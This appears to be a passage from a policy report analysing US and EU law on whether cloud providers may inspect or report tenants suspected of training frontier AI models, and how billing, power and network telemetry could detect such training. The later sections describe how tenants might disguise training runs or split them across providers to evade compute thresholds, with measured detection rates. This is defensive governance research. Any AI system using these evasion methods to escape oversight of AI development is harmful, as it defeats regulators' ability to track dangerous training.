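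Under this rule, a provider could give records of a tenant's chip-hours to an independent auditor, if the contract allowed it. It could also give them to a foreign government, because the SCA defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. An auditor that is not a provider could then pass the records to a US agency without breaching the SCA. But if the agency had arranged this, the tenant could argue that the auditor was acting for the government, which would raise Fourth Amendment questions about unreasonable searches.

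Telemetry about one tenant is probably a record too, since the ban covers any "information pertaining to" a customer. The same goes for a conclusion the provider draws from it, such as "this customer appears to be training a frontier model". Even a hint that an agency should subpoena a particular customer's records would reveal something about that customer. Total figures for a data centre with many tenants would not reveal anything about a particular customer, unless one tenant was so large that its usage could be inferred from the total.

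A provider may voluntarily give content or records to a US agency in several situations, but without the customer's consent it would struggle to justify a routine report on a training run.

- **Emergencies.** The provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". Evidence that a tenant was about to release a pathogen would qualify. A three-month training run that might produce a dangerous model probably would not, because the agency would have time to get a court order.
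- **Protecting the provider.** The "rights or property" exception appears here as well. A provider could report a customer that had defrauded it, and could perhaps report one whose false identity had exposed it to sanctions penalties.
- **Content found by accident.** A provider may give law enforcement content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime. An engineer who came across evidence of sanctions evasion while repairing a storage fault could rely on this, as far as the SCA is concerned. A team that had searched the files for such evidence could not.
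- **Consent.** The customer may agree to the disclosure.

Customer consent is the most practical basis for a voluntary reporting scheme. A 1986 House report, discussed in the California Court of Appeal's *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), suggested that users could give implied consent to a disclosure by using a service whose published rules describe it. A provider could therefore state in its terms that it will report the identity and chip-hours of any customer above a certain size. A clear clause that the customer signs would be safer than a policy on a web page.

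A compulsory reporting scheme raises a different problem, because the SCA lists the legal tools the government can use to demand records, and a standing duty to report every large customer is not one of them. If the duty came only from an agency's rule, a tenant could object that the agency was requiring what a statute forbids. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers was open to that objection. Congress could remove the objection by including an exception to section 2702 in the law that creates the duty.

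### How a broad inspection right can backfire

A provider that wanted to monitor workloads might add a contract term allowing it to inspect anything on its machines. That term would give it consent under the Wiretap Act, but it could also remove the Stored Communications Act's protection from the tenant's files. Under that act, a remote computing service has to keep content confidential only if it holds the content solely to provide storage or processing and is "not authorized to access" it to provide other services.

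The California Court of Appeal applied that condition in *Snap*. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother Samuel, wanted messages from Samuel's social media accounts for his defence. Snap and Meta refused to supply them, citing the SCA. The court ruled in July 2024 that the SCA did not apply, because users had agreed to let both companies use their content for business purposes. Snap's terms, for instance, let it review content "at any time and for any reason". The court ordered the companies to give the messages to the trial judge, who would decide whether Pina should have them.

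Snap warned that companies would have to choose between policing their platforms and keeping the SCA's protection for their users. The court replied that a company outside the SCA could still report wrongdoing to the authorities voluntarily. It added that contracts with users would still limit disclosure, and that a company known for giving away its users' messages would soon lose its customers.

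The same reasoning could hurt a cloud tenant. If a provider's terms let it read training code to check that customers follow AI safety rules, a court that followed *Snap* could hold that the SCA now left the provider free to volunteer the code to an agency. Private litigants would benefit too. As Bloomberg Law explains, the SCA has no exception for demands in civil lawsuits, so a covered provider can refuse to hand over content. Without that protection, authors suing an AI developer over copyright could try to subpoena the training data directly from the developer's cloud provider.

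The tenant could respond that the SCA refers to access for the purpose of providing other *services*, and that inspecting a customer on a regulator's behalf is hardly a service to that customer. But the judges in *Snap* were concerned with whether the companies could use the content for their own purposes, and a provider that inspects files to reduce its own legal risk is arguably doing that.

Read literally, the statute as interpreted in *Snap* could let a provider with broad inspection rights voluntarily give a government agency a tenant's code but not its invoices. The condition about authorised access appears in the rule on content but not in the separate ban on giving records to government. The court did not address that possibility, and some of its language suggests that such a company falls outside the SCA entirely.

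A drafter can reduce the risk by narrowing the monitoring clause. A clause that covers only identity, billing and telemetry gives the provider no new right to open content. If the provider also needs access to content, the clause can allow it only for running and securing the service or complying with a legal demand.

*Snap* is not settled law. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, an appellate law firm's case summary. In March 2026, Meta's *Defendant-Adverse Party’s Answering Brief on the Merits* (2026) in another case still cited the lower court's decision and no later ruling. While review is pending, the lower court's decision does not bind other California courts, and no state court's reading of a federal statute binds federal courts.

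The decision has also drawn sharp criticism. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argued that it upset a decades-old understanding of the SCA. Swift (2025), in *California murder case involving Snap, Meta data could gut privacy bulwark*, reported similar warnings from Reddit, Pinterest, X and Microsoft, though criminal defence lawyers disagreed. Microsoft is a large cloud provider as well as an email host, so it has reason to worry about how far the decision extends.

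The Oregon Supreme Court has since considered a similar demand in *State of Oregon v. David Ayon-Urbano* (2026), where the defendant wanted Instagram messages that he thought would support his claim of self-defence. In June 2026 the court declined to make Meta provide them, as Hill (2026) reported in *Oregon Supreme Court won’t force social media disclosure*. But according to Meta's brief, the defendant had accepted that the SCA barred disclosure and argued only that the bar violated his constitutional right to obtain evidence. The outcome therefore gives little guidance on whether a provider's inspection rights can remove the SCA's protection.

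### The cybersecurity exception

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately allows a private company to monitor its own information systems, and the data stored on them or passing through them, for a "cybersecurity purpose", even if other laws would forbid it. The company needs written consent to monitor someone else's system, and a tenant could argue that the software it runs on a rented machine is the tenant's own system. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring that follows its rules, and lets them share technical signs of an attack with the government despite the SCA.

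These powers would help a provider that suspected hackers had taken over a tenant's cluster, or that a tenant was using its model to break into other companies' systems. They would not help it check for frontier training, because a cybersecurity purpose means protecting systems or data from a security threat or vulnerability, and a large training run is neither. The Act also leaves existing contracts intact, so a provider that had promised not to open customer content would still have to keep that promise.

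The Act may soon expire. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* explains that it first expired on 30 September 2025 and that Congress has since extended it only for short periods. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A monitoring scheme that needs to last for years should not depend on this Act.

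### Applying the rules to the hypothetical tenant

The provider that rented 40,000 chips to the hypothetical tenant can lawfully compare the tenant's description of its work, "scientific simulation", with the tenant's identity and bill and the cluster's power consumption. If the provider concludes that the tenant is probably training a frontier model, it can ask the tenant to explain, but it generally cannot voluntarily report its suspicion to the Commerce Department.

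The table applies when the provider serves the public, the tenant has not consented to inspection or disclosure, and there is no emergency or legal demand. It covers only federal communications law, so a contract may forbid what the table lists as allowed.

| Layer | May the provider look? | May it volunteer the result to a US agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Yes | No, unless needed to protect its own rights or property |
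| Billing data | Yes | No, with the same exception |
| Cluster telemetry | Yes, if it measures traffic without reading it | No for this tenant; yes for totals that do not reveal it |
| Node telemetry | Probably, if the measurements do not capture content | Probably not |
| Code and data in storage | Yes | No, unless it found apparent evidence of a crime by accident or must protect its rights or property |
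| Code and data moving between machines | Only as needed to run the service or protect its rights or property, or perhaps in the ordinary course of business | No, with similar exceptions |

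## Checking European data-protection law: the provider as processor

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits what a cloud provider may do with information about people, including information it only stores for a customer. Opening a file and disclosing it are both "processing", and the provider needs a lawful reason for each. US communications law, by contrast, mainly restricts disclosure and leaves a provider largely free to read stored files.

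The GDPR covers a provider's activities in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the machines are. A US cloud company whose Irish subsidiary sells capacity on machines in Texas may therefore have to comply. A provider that rents out a data centre in Finland to a US developer may also have to comply, even if the developer falls outside the GDPR.

### Which records concern people

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable "natural person", so companies have no data-protection rights of their own. The hypothetical tenant's order for 40,000 chips is information about a business, so the provider can generally study it without considering the GDPR. A bill for a one-person business may be personal data, because it can describe that person's economic activity.

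Tenants' files often contain personal data. Training sets gathered from the web include names, photographs and forum posts, and a chatbot's logs include whatever its users typed. Model weights are harder to classify. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it is insignificant.

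A provider checking for signs of frontier training would look first at scripts and settings files, which can show the model's size and the length of the run. Training scripts may contain nothing more personal than an engineer's name in a comment, so the GDPR does little to protect a developer's trade secrets, and the contract matters far more. The GDPR becomes a serious obstacle when an inspection reaches datasets or user logs, and an inspector may not know which files contain such data until someone opens them.

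### When telemetry becomes personal data

Telemetry is personal data if it relates to someone the company holding it can identify. The EU's highest court considered both conditions in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The case began after a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection regulator for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

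The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the ruling. The comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. However, coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, since the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the Court called that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's.

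Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous* explains how to test whether data are personal. If a company holds the additional information needed to identify someone, the data are personal in its hands. Otherwise, the company must assess whether the risk of identification is insignificant, given the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

Power readings from the hypothetical tenant's cluster would rarely be personal data, because they describe a company's machines. A log showing that user 4417 started a job at two in the morning relates to an engineer, so it is likely to be personal data. Replacing the engineer's name with a number does little to change that, because the provider can usually look the number up in its account records.

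The ruling makes more difference if the provider sends the log to an outside auditor. An auditor with no realistic way to trace user 4417 may not be handling personal data, whereas a regulator that also holds the tenant's staff list probably is. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) describes the Court's approach as contextual, so a monitoring scheme needs a separate assessment for each organisation that receives the records. The provider would still have to tell the engineers which organisations might receive their data. It could avoid most of these problems by measuring whole clusters and deleting user numbers before classifying workloads.

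### Who decides why the data are used

The GDPR assigns most duties according to two roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud provider is usually a controller for the names and payment details in its own customer records. A tenant is usually the controller for the files it stores, with the provider as its processor.

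The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) are the main guidance on these roles. The legal site JD Supra's summary of the 2020 draft explains that regulators look at the facts of each processing operation. A provider can therefore be a processor when it backs up a dataset and a controller when it searches the same dataset for its own purposes, whatever role the contract gives it.

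Article 28 requires a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. Even then, it must normally tell the controller about the legal requirement before processing the data. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

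### Opening the tenant's files

Suppose a provider in Ireland hosts the hypothetical tenant's files, and its engineers open the training dataset to check whether the "scientific simulation" is really a frontier training run. The tenant has not agreed to the inspection, and no law requires it.

The provider would have to look first to the tenant's instructions, and standard terms such as Google's probably do not include an instruction to investigate the tenant. An explicit inspection clause would help the provider defend a claim for breach of contract, but it would not necessarily keep the provider a processor. If the provider checks workloads to satisfy its own safety policy or to help a government, it has chosen the purpose itself, and the tenant has only agreed not to object.

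A provider that searches a customer's data without the customer's instruction or an EU legal duty becomes a controller for that search. It then needs its own legal basis, has to consider how to inform the people in the dataset, and may have to carry out an impact assessment before it begins. Even with a legal basis, it would still have breached the processor rules, which can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double for processing without a legal basis.

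The provider would also struggle to keep the search secret. Under the GDPR, a data breach includes unauthorised access resulting from a breach of security. If engineers bypassed access controls to open the files, the provider would arguably have to notify the tenant without undue delay. The tenant would then normally have 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

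A demand from outside the EU does not release a processor from its GDPR obligations, even if its contract lets it depart from its instructions when "required to do so by law or binding order of a governmental body". The EDPB reached this conclusion about such wording in Opinion 22/2024, which the Danish regulator had requested. AWS's standard agreement has a similar exception. The wording does not in itself infringe Article 28, as Alston Privacy notes, so a provider can keep the clause but cannot rely on it as a defence.

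The opinion also rejected the idea that the clause is an instruction from the customer. IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains* finds part of that reasoning weak, because an instruction could in principle cover such processing. Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts* concludes that, in practice, a processor may not process data because US law requires it unless the controller has instructed it to. Orders from foreign courts and agencies also raise questions under Article 48 of the GDPR.

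### Finding a legal basis

Article 6 lists six legal bases, and four of them are of little use to the provider. Consent would have to come from the people whose data is in the dataset, who may number in the millions, because the tenant cannot give it for them. The contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data the provider uses. "Vital interests" might cover an imminent threat to life, but hardly a general worry about powerful models. A public task must rest on EU or member-state law, and no such law gives cloud companies the task of policing AI training.

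**Legal obligation** would be the most suitable basis for a monitoring scheme, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. A reporting rule from the US Commerce Department would not qualify, nor would a voluntary commitment by the provider, such as one made in an industry safety agreement.

A provider relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis has to identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on the test in October 2024, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts opinion on processors and guidelines on legitimate interests*.

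A provider has a commercial interest in avoiding penalties for serving a sanctioned company, but it has a weaker claim to a legitimate interest if it only wants to help the authorities. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to fight crime, because that aim was unrelated to its business. A provider that searched files on a government's behalf would face the same objection.

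Even a provider worried about sanctions would have trouble showing that inspecting a tenant's files was necessary, because it could first check identity documents, study the power readings and ask the tenant for an explanation. The balancing test also favours people who have never heard of the provider and would not expect its engineers to read their posts or medical questions. An automated tool that read only the settings files and kept only the model's size would have a reasonable chance of passing, but a search of the whole dataset probably would not.

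Article 32 of the GDPR, which covers security, is a poor justification for searching a customer's files. It requires controllers and processors to protect personal data against dangers such as loss and unauthorised access. That supports malware scans and intrusion detection, and the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest. But an authorised customer training a large model on its own data poses no security threat of this kind. Article 32 also obliges the provider to ensure that its staff handle personal data only on the controller's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise.

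**Compatible reuse.** A controller may sometimes reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include the link between the purposes, the controller's relationship with the people concerned, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for those people and the safeguards. A provider that collected a contact's name to manage an account could plausibly reuse it to verify who controls the tenant. The argument fails for the tenant's dataset because the provider received it to store and process for a customer, and investigating that customer has little connection with that purpose.

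### Sensitive data

Article 9 is stricter still. It prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, someone's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not legitimate interests. The public-interest exception again requires a basis in EU or member-state law.

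A large set of web pages almost certainly contains some sensitive data, and the exception for published data would cover only part of it, because many pages reveal facts about people who did not publish them. In the *Meta* case, the Court also held that if an organisation collects a mixed set of data without being able to separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. A provider that copied a training set to examine it would therefore risk breaching Article 9, even if it only wanted to know the file sizes.

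The table covers only the GDPR and assumes that no EU or member-state law requires the check.

| Record | Personal data? | Provider's likely role | Can the provider use it to check for frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chip-hours | No | None under the GDPR | Yes |
| Names and logins of the tenant's staff | Yes | Controller | Probably, to verify identity |
| Power and traffic totals for a cluster | Rarely | Usually none under the GDPR | Yes |
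| Job logs for individual users | Yes | Depends on why the provider keeps them | Perhaps, but it should remove user numbers first |
| Training scripts and settings | Seldom more than engineers' names | Processor for any personal data | Arguable if the check is narrow |
| Datasets and chatbot logs | Often, including sensitive data | Processor | Almost certainly not |

### The Microsoft 365 case

The European Commission's dispute over Microsoft 365 shows how closely a regulator may examine the instructions a customer gives its provider. On 8 March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the data-protection rules for EU institutions. Among other failings, the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The EDPS ordered the Commission to bring its use of the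 software into compliance and to stop data flows to Microsoft and its affiliates and subcontractors in countries without an EU adequacy decision, which certifies that a country protects data well enough. Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported that both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the EDPS's decision in court.

The enforcement case ended in July 2025 without a fine. Wiewiórowski (2025), the head of the EDPS, wrote in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was now "in control of what happens" in its use of the service. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, given Microsoft binding documented instructions, and limited transfers to named countries. The EDPS announced the result on 28 July in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025).

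The new terms on disclosure are the most relevant to monitoring. For data processed within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Wiewiórowski concluded that Microsoft and its subcontractors would disclose the Commission's personal data only if EU or member-state law required it, and that only such law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request. For data processed elsewhere, a foreign law could have the same effect if its protections were essentially equivalent to the EU's.

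These are contractual commitments, and the letter is not evidence of how Microsoft would respond to a secret order from another government. They also protect only the Commission, a very large customer with a regulator pressing it to negotiate. A small firm on Microsoft's standard terms cannot assume it has the same protection. The EDPS addressed its orders to the customer, so a tenant that accepts vague monitoring terms may itself have to answer to a regulator.

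### Would the proposed GDPR amendments help?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS objected. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the definition to state what personal data are rather than what they are not.

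National governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and add wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A Council working paper had suggested putting such wording in a new Article 29a. A draft from 3 September stated that coded data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026).

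None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. Wording like the September draft's would make it easier to send coded telemetry to an auditor, but it would change little for the provider, which can still match the codes to its customers' staff.

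The governments also want to make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when training AI on personal data. That would help a developer justify its own training run, but it would not give the developer's cloud provider a reason to inspect the dataset.

### The AI Act does not supply an inspection duty

The EU's AI Act does not require cloud companies to inspect their tenants' workloads. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that only rents out machines is not a provider. The 2026 amendments left the law's main provisions in place, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

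As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. A cloud company that develops its own model has these duties for that model, but they do not authorize it to search a tenant's files.

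EU lawmakers could create an inspection duty, but a general one would conflict with the Digital Services Act, which bars authorities from imposing general monitoring obligations on hosting companies. Lawmakers have made exceptions to privacy rules before, such as a temporary one that let messaging services scan for child-abuse images. To provide a legal basis under the GDPR, a new law would have to state the purpose of the processing and be proportionate to a legitimate public aim. It could also specify which data the provider may examine, who may receive them and how long anyone may keep them. A duty to report company names and chip-hours should pass that test easily because it would involve very little personal data. Lawmakers would find it much harder to defend a duty to search datasets, because they would have to explain why billing records were not enough.

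## Estimating from billing and telemetry whether a tenant is training a frontier model

US and European law both leave a provider fairly free to study a corporate tenant's bill and the behaviour of the machines it rents. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that these records would probably show what type of job a customer was running and how many operations it used. They call the first task workload classification and the second compute accounting, and they proposed a procedure that combines them:

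1. List the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and ignore customers who rent anything less.
2. Calculate the most operations each remaining customer could have performed.
3. Verify the customer's identity and ask what it intends to run.
4. Compare the answer with telemetry, using a classifier built from examples of known workloads.
5. Investigate further where the classifier is unsure or contradicts the customer.

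This was a proposal with little evidence to support its technical steps. Researchers have since tested the comparison with telemetry on newer chips, with encouraging results. But developers have also learned to train capable models with fewer operations, which makes it harder to decide which customers to ignore.

### Counting operations

A provider can estimate a tenant's operations with one multiplication:

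operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the tenant's software achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its bills, and the peak speed from the manufacturer, so utilisation is the only figure it has to assume.

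The hypothetical tenant rented 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Heim and colleagues assume a utilisation of 34%:

40,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7.776 million ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶

At that rate the tenant would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the ninth day and 10²⁶ after 86 days.

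Heim and colleagues' estimate of 5.4 million chip-days, equivalent to 60,000 H100s for 90 days, looks too high. By the formula, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.57 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A provider that set its filter at 60,000 chips would miss the hypothetical tenant.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and numerical precision. The tenant would reach 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 50%. 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak speed, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that developers have used it for large training runs. A provider should therefore calculate a range and screen tenants using the high end.

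The provider could also measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute. Power draw gives a rougher indication, though it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect measurement would not show how the tenant divided its chips among jobs. Network layout can narrow this down, since two machines that cannot communicate cannot take part in the same run.

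Dean and Larsen want developers to keep logs that would record that division job by job. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. A cloud provider could compare such a log with its own billing total to find missing chip-hours, but not mislabelled ones. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

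### What training looks like from outside

The hypothetical tenant's 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations were enough to train a frontier model. The provider has to look at how the cluster behaves to judge whether the tenant trained one.

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, exchange results so that they can all update the model in the same way, and repeat. The chips therefore stay busy at a steady level and send heavy, regular traffic over the internal network, but exchange little data with the internet. When a model is serving users, the load instead varies as requests arrive.

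The cycle also affects the electricity supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that during training, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they communicate, so consumption rises and falls about once a second. A server answering users adds and drops requests at every step, so its power use has no stable rhythm. The swings from training are large enough that data-centre operators already have to manage them.

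| Signal | Large training run | Serving a model | Can the provider read it on bare metal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | High and steady | Varies with demand | With difficulty |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in repeating patterns | Less regular | Yes |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | Continual requests and answers | Yes |
| Power draw | Regular cycle | No stable cycle | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Often low | Often low | With difficulty |

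The last column matters because frontier developers often rent bare-metal machines, where the provider controls little beyond the network and the power supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as chips.

These signals distinguish training from serving better than they distinguish it from the "scientific simulation" that the hypothetical tenant declared, because many simulations also calculate a step, exchange results between machines and repeat. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle triggers it too.

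Numerical precision would be a better test of this tenant's claim. AI work commonly uses low-precision numbers and most scientific computing does not, although Scher and Thiergart warn that precision does not reliably distinguish training from serving. The provider would need detailed counters from inside the tenant's machines to measure precision, which Heim and colleagues consider unusual for an individual customer.

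### Tests of the classifiers

The best evidence Heim and colleagues had came from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains telemetry from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. That is easier than finding a frontier run in a commercial cloud, because the classifiers chose from a short list of known designs and nobody was trying to mislead them. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, with more uniform software than real customers use.

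*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested the more relevant distinction between training and everything else. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine routine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these runs, 65 were scientific computing. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

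The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time. Heim and colleagues had expected that providers might need a separate classifier for each configuration, so one that works across chip models could save them a lot of work.

But none of these experiments used more than eight chips at once, and the hypothetical tenant has the equivalent of 5,000 eight-chip machines. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that a cloud tenant does not control the operating system of the machines it rents. A bare-metal tenant does control the operating system, so it could withhold or falsify the readings.

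A provider can avoid that problem by measuring power outside the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with a probe on one chip and found that the part of the cycle in which the chip updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256. But putting a probe on every chip would require a large installation.

Kimpson and colleagues' method requires much less of the provider: one meter, read at least twice a second, for a whole facility. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They have not tried it on a real data centre. The field has good measurements from a handful of chips and good simulations of a large site, but no published test on a working frontier cluster.

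Another approach relies more on the tenant's declaration. The provider records the declared work and looks for departures from it, rather than learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 whose declared work was serving a small model. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes he inserted, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

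For the hypothetical tenant, this would mean recording a simulation that both sides agreed was genuine and comparing the next three months with it. The recording would have to cover everything the tenant planned to do. When Kimpson left out a declared activity entirely, the monitor raised constant alarms, which at least showed that something was wrong. Some other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm. He suggests periodically testing the monitor on work known to be training.

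### Why half the flags could be false

Even an accurate classifier's flags will often be wrong if few tenants are training frontier models. Suppose 10 of a provider's 200 large tenants are training one, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of those 10 and 5% of the other 190. On average, it will correctly flag 9.5 tenants and wrongly flag another 9.5, so half of its flags will be false.

Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would improve this somewhat. The provider would correctly flag about 9.9 tenants and wrongly flag 5.8, so 37% of the flags would be false, if none of the other 190 tenants were training anything. In practice the share would be higher, because many of them would be training small models and a classifier built to recognise training would flag them too.

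Filtering by hardware helps more than improving the classifier. If only 40 of the 200 tenants had rented enough chips to reach the threshold, including all 10 that were training frontier models, the classifier with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag 1.5 tenants instead of 9.5. About 14% of the flags would then be false. A provider that ran its classifier on every customer would lose most of this advantage.

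Continuous monitoring multiplies false alarms. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one every 8.8 hours, a provider would see about 245 per chip over 90 days and nearly 10 million across 40,000 chips. That rate is unreliable because it rests on a single alarm, but any provider watching a large cluster would have to combine many readings before it flagged a tenant. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a full day of facility readings could reduce false alarms to 0.1% per run. But combining readings removes only random errors, so a simulation with a regular rhythm would still look like training every day.

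The harm from wrongly flagging a tenant depends on what the provider does next. If it writes to ask the tenant for an explanation, ten unnecessary letters do little harm. If it reports the tenant to a regulator, an innocent company may face an investigation, and Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate could be prohibitively high. This is a good reason for providers to respond to a flag by questioning the tenant, regardless of how much knowledge the law may later attribute to them.

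### Tenants that disguise their work

All of these teams except the Supercloud team also tested detection against tenants or operators who try to hide training. Detection held up against most hiding methods but fell sharply against a few unfamiliar ones. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's improved classifier caught 43% of disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell as low as 48% for some models, but a second check raised it to at least 98%.

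Disguising a training run makes it slower and more expensive. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. At 69%, the hypothetical tenant would need more than three times as many chip-hours to finish the same run, and its bill would rise from $432 million to about $1.4 billion. The provider would see the extra chip-hours in its billing records. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against a facility meter required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

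These costs come from small experiments, and someone with a frontier developer's budget might find a cheaper way to disguise training. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts its disguise in response to the monitor. A provider can reasonably expect telemetry to catch careless or moderately determined tenants, but a clean result does not prove that a tenant with strong reasons to hide isn't training a frontier model.

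### Work split between providers

*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions that training thresholds depend on. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Splitting a training run undermines the first condition.

Suppose the hypothetical tenant trained for 45 days with one provider and then moved the partly trained model to another. Each provider would count about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the 10²⁶ threshold. For this reason, Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Each would measure about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, fast enough to reach 10²⁶ within three months. A rule based on the rate would also catch customers who rent a large cluster for only a week, so the provider would have to question more tenants.

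The rate also must be set carefully. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The hypothetical tenant's cluster peaks at about 4 × 10¹⁹ in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would have been below that threshold, even though a training run on it could exceed the order's separate threshold for training runs.

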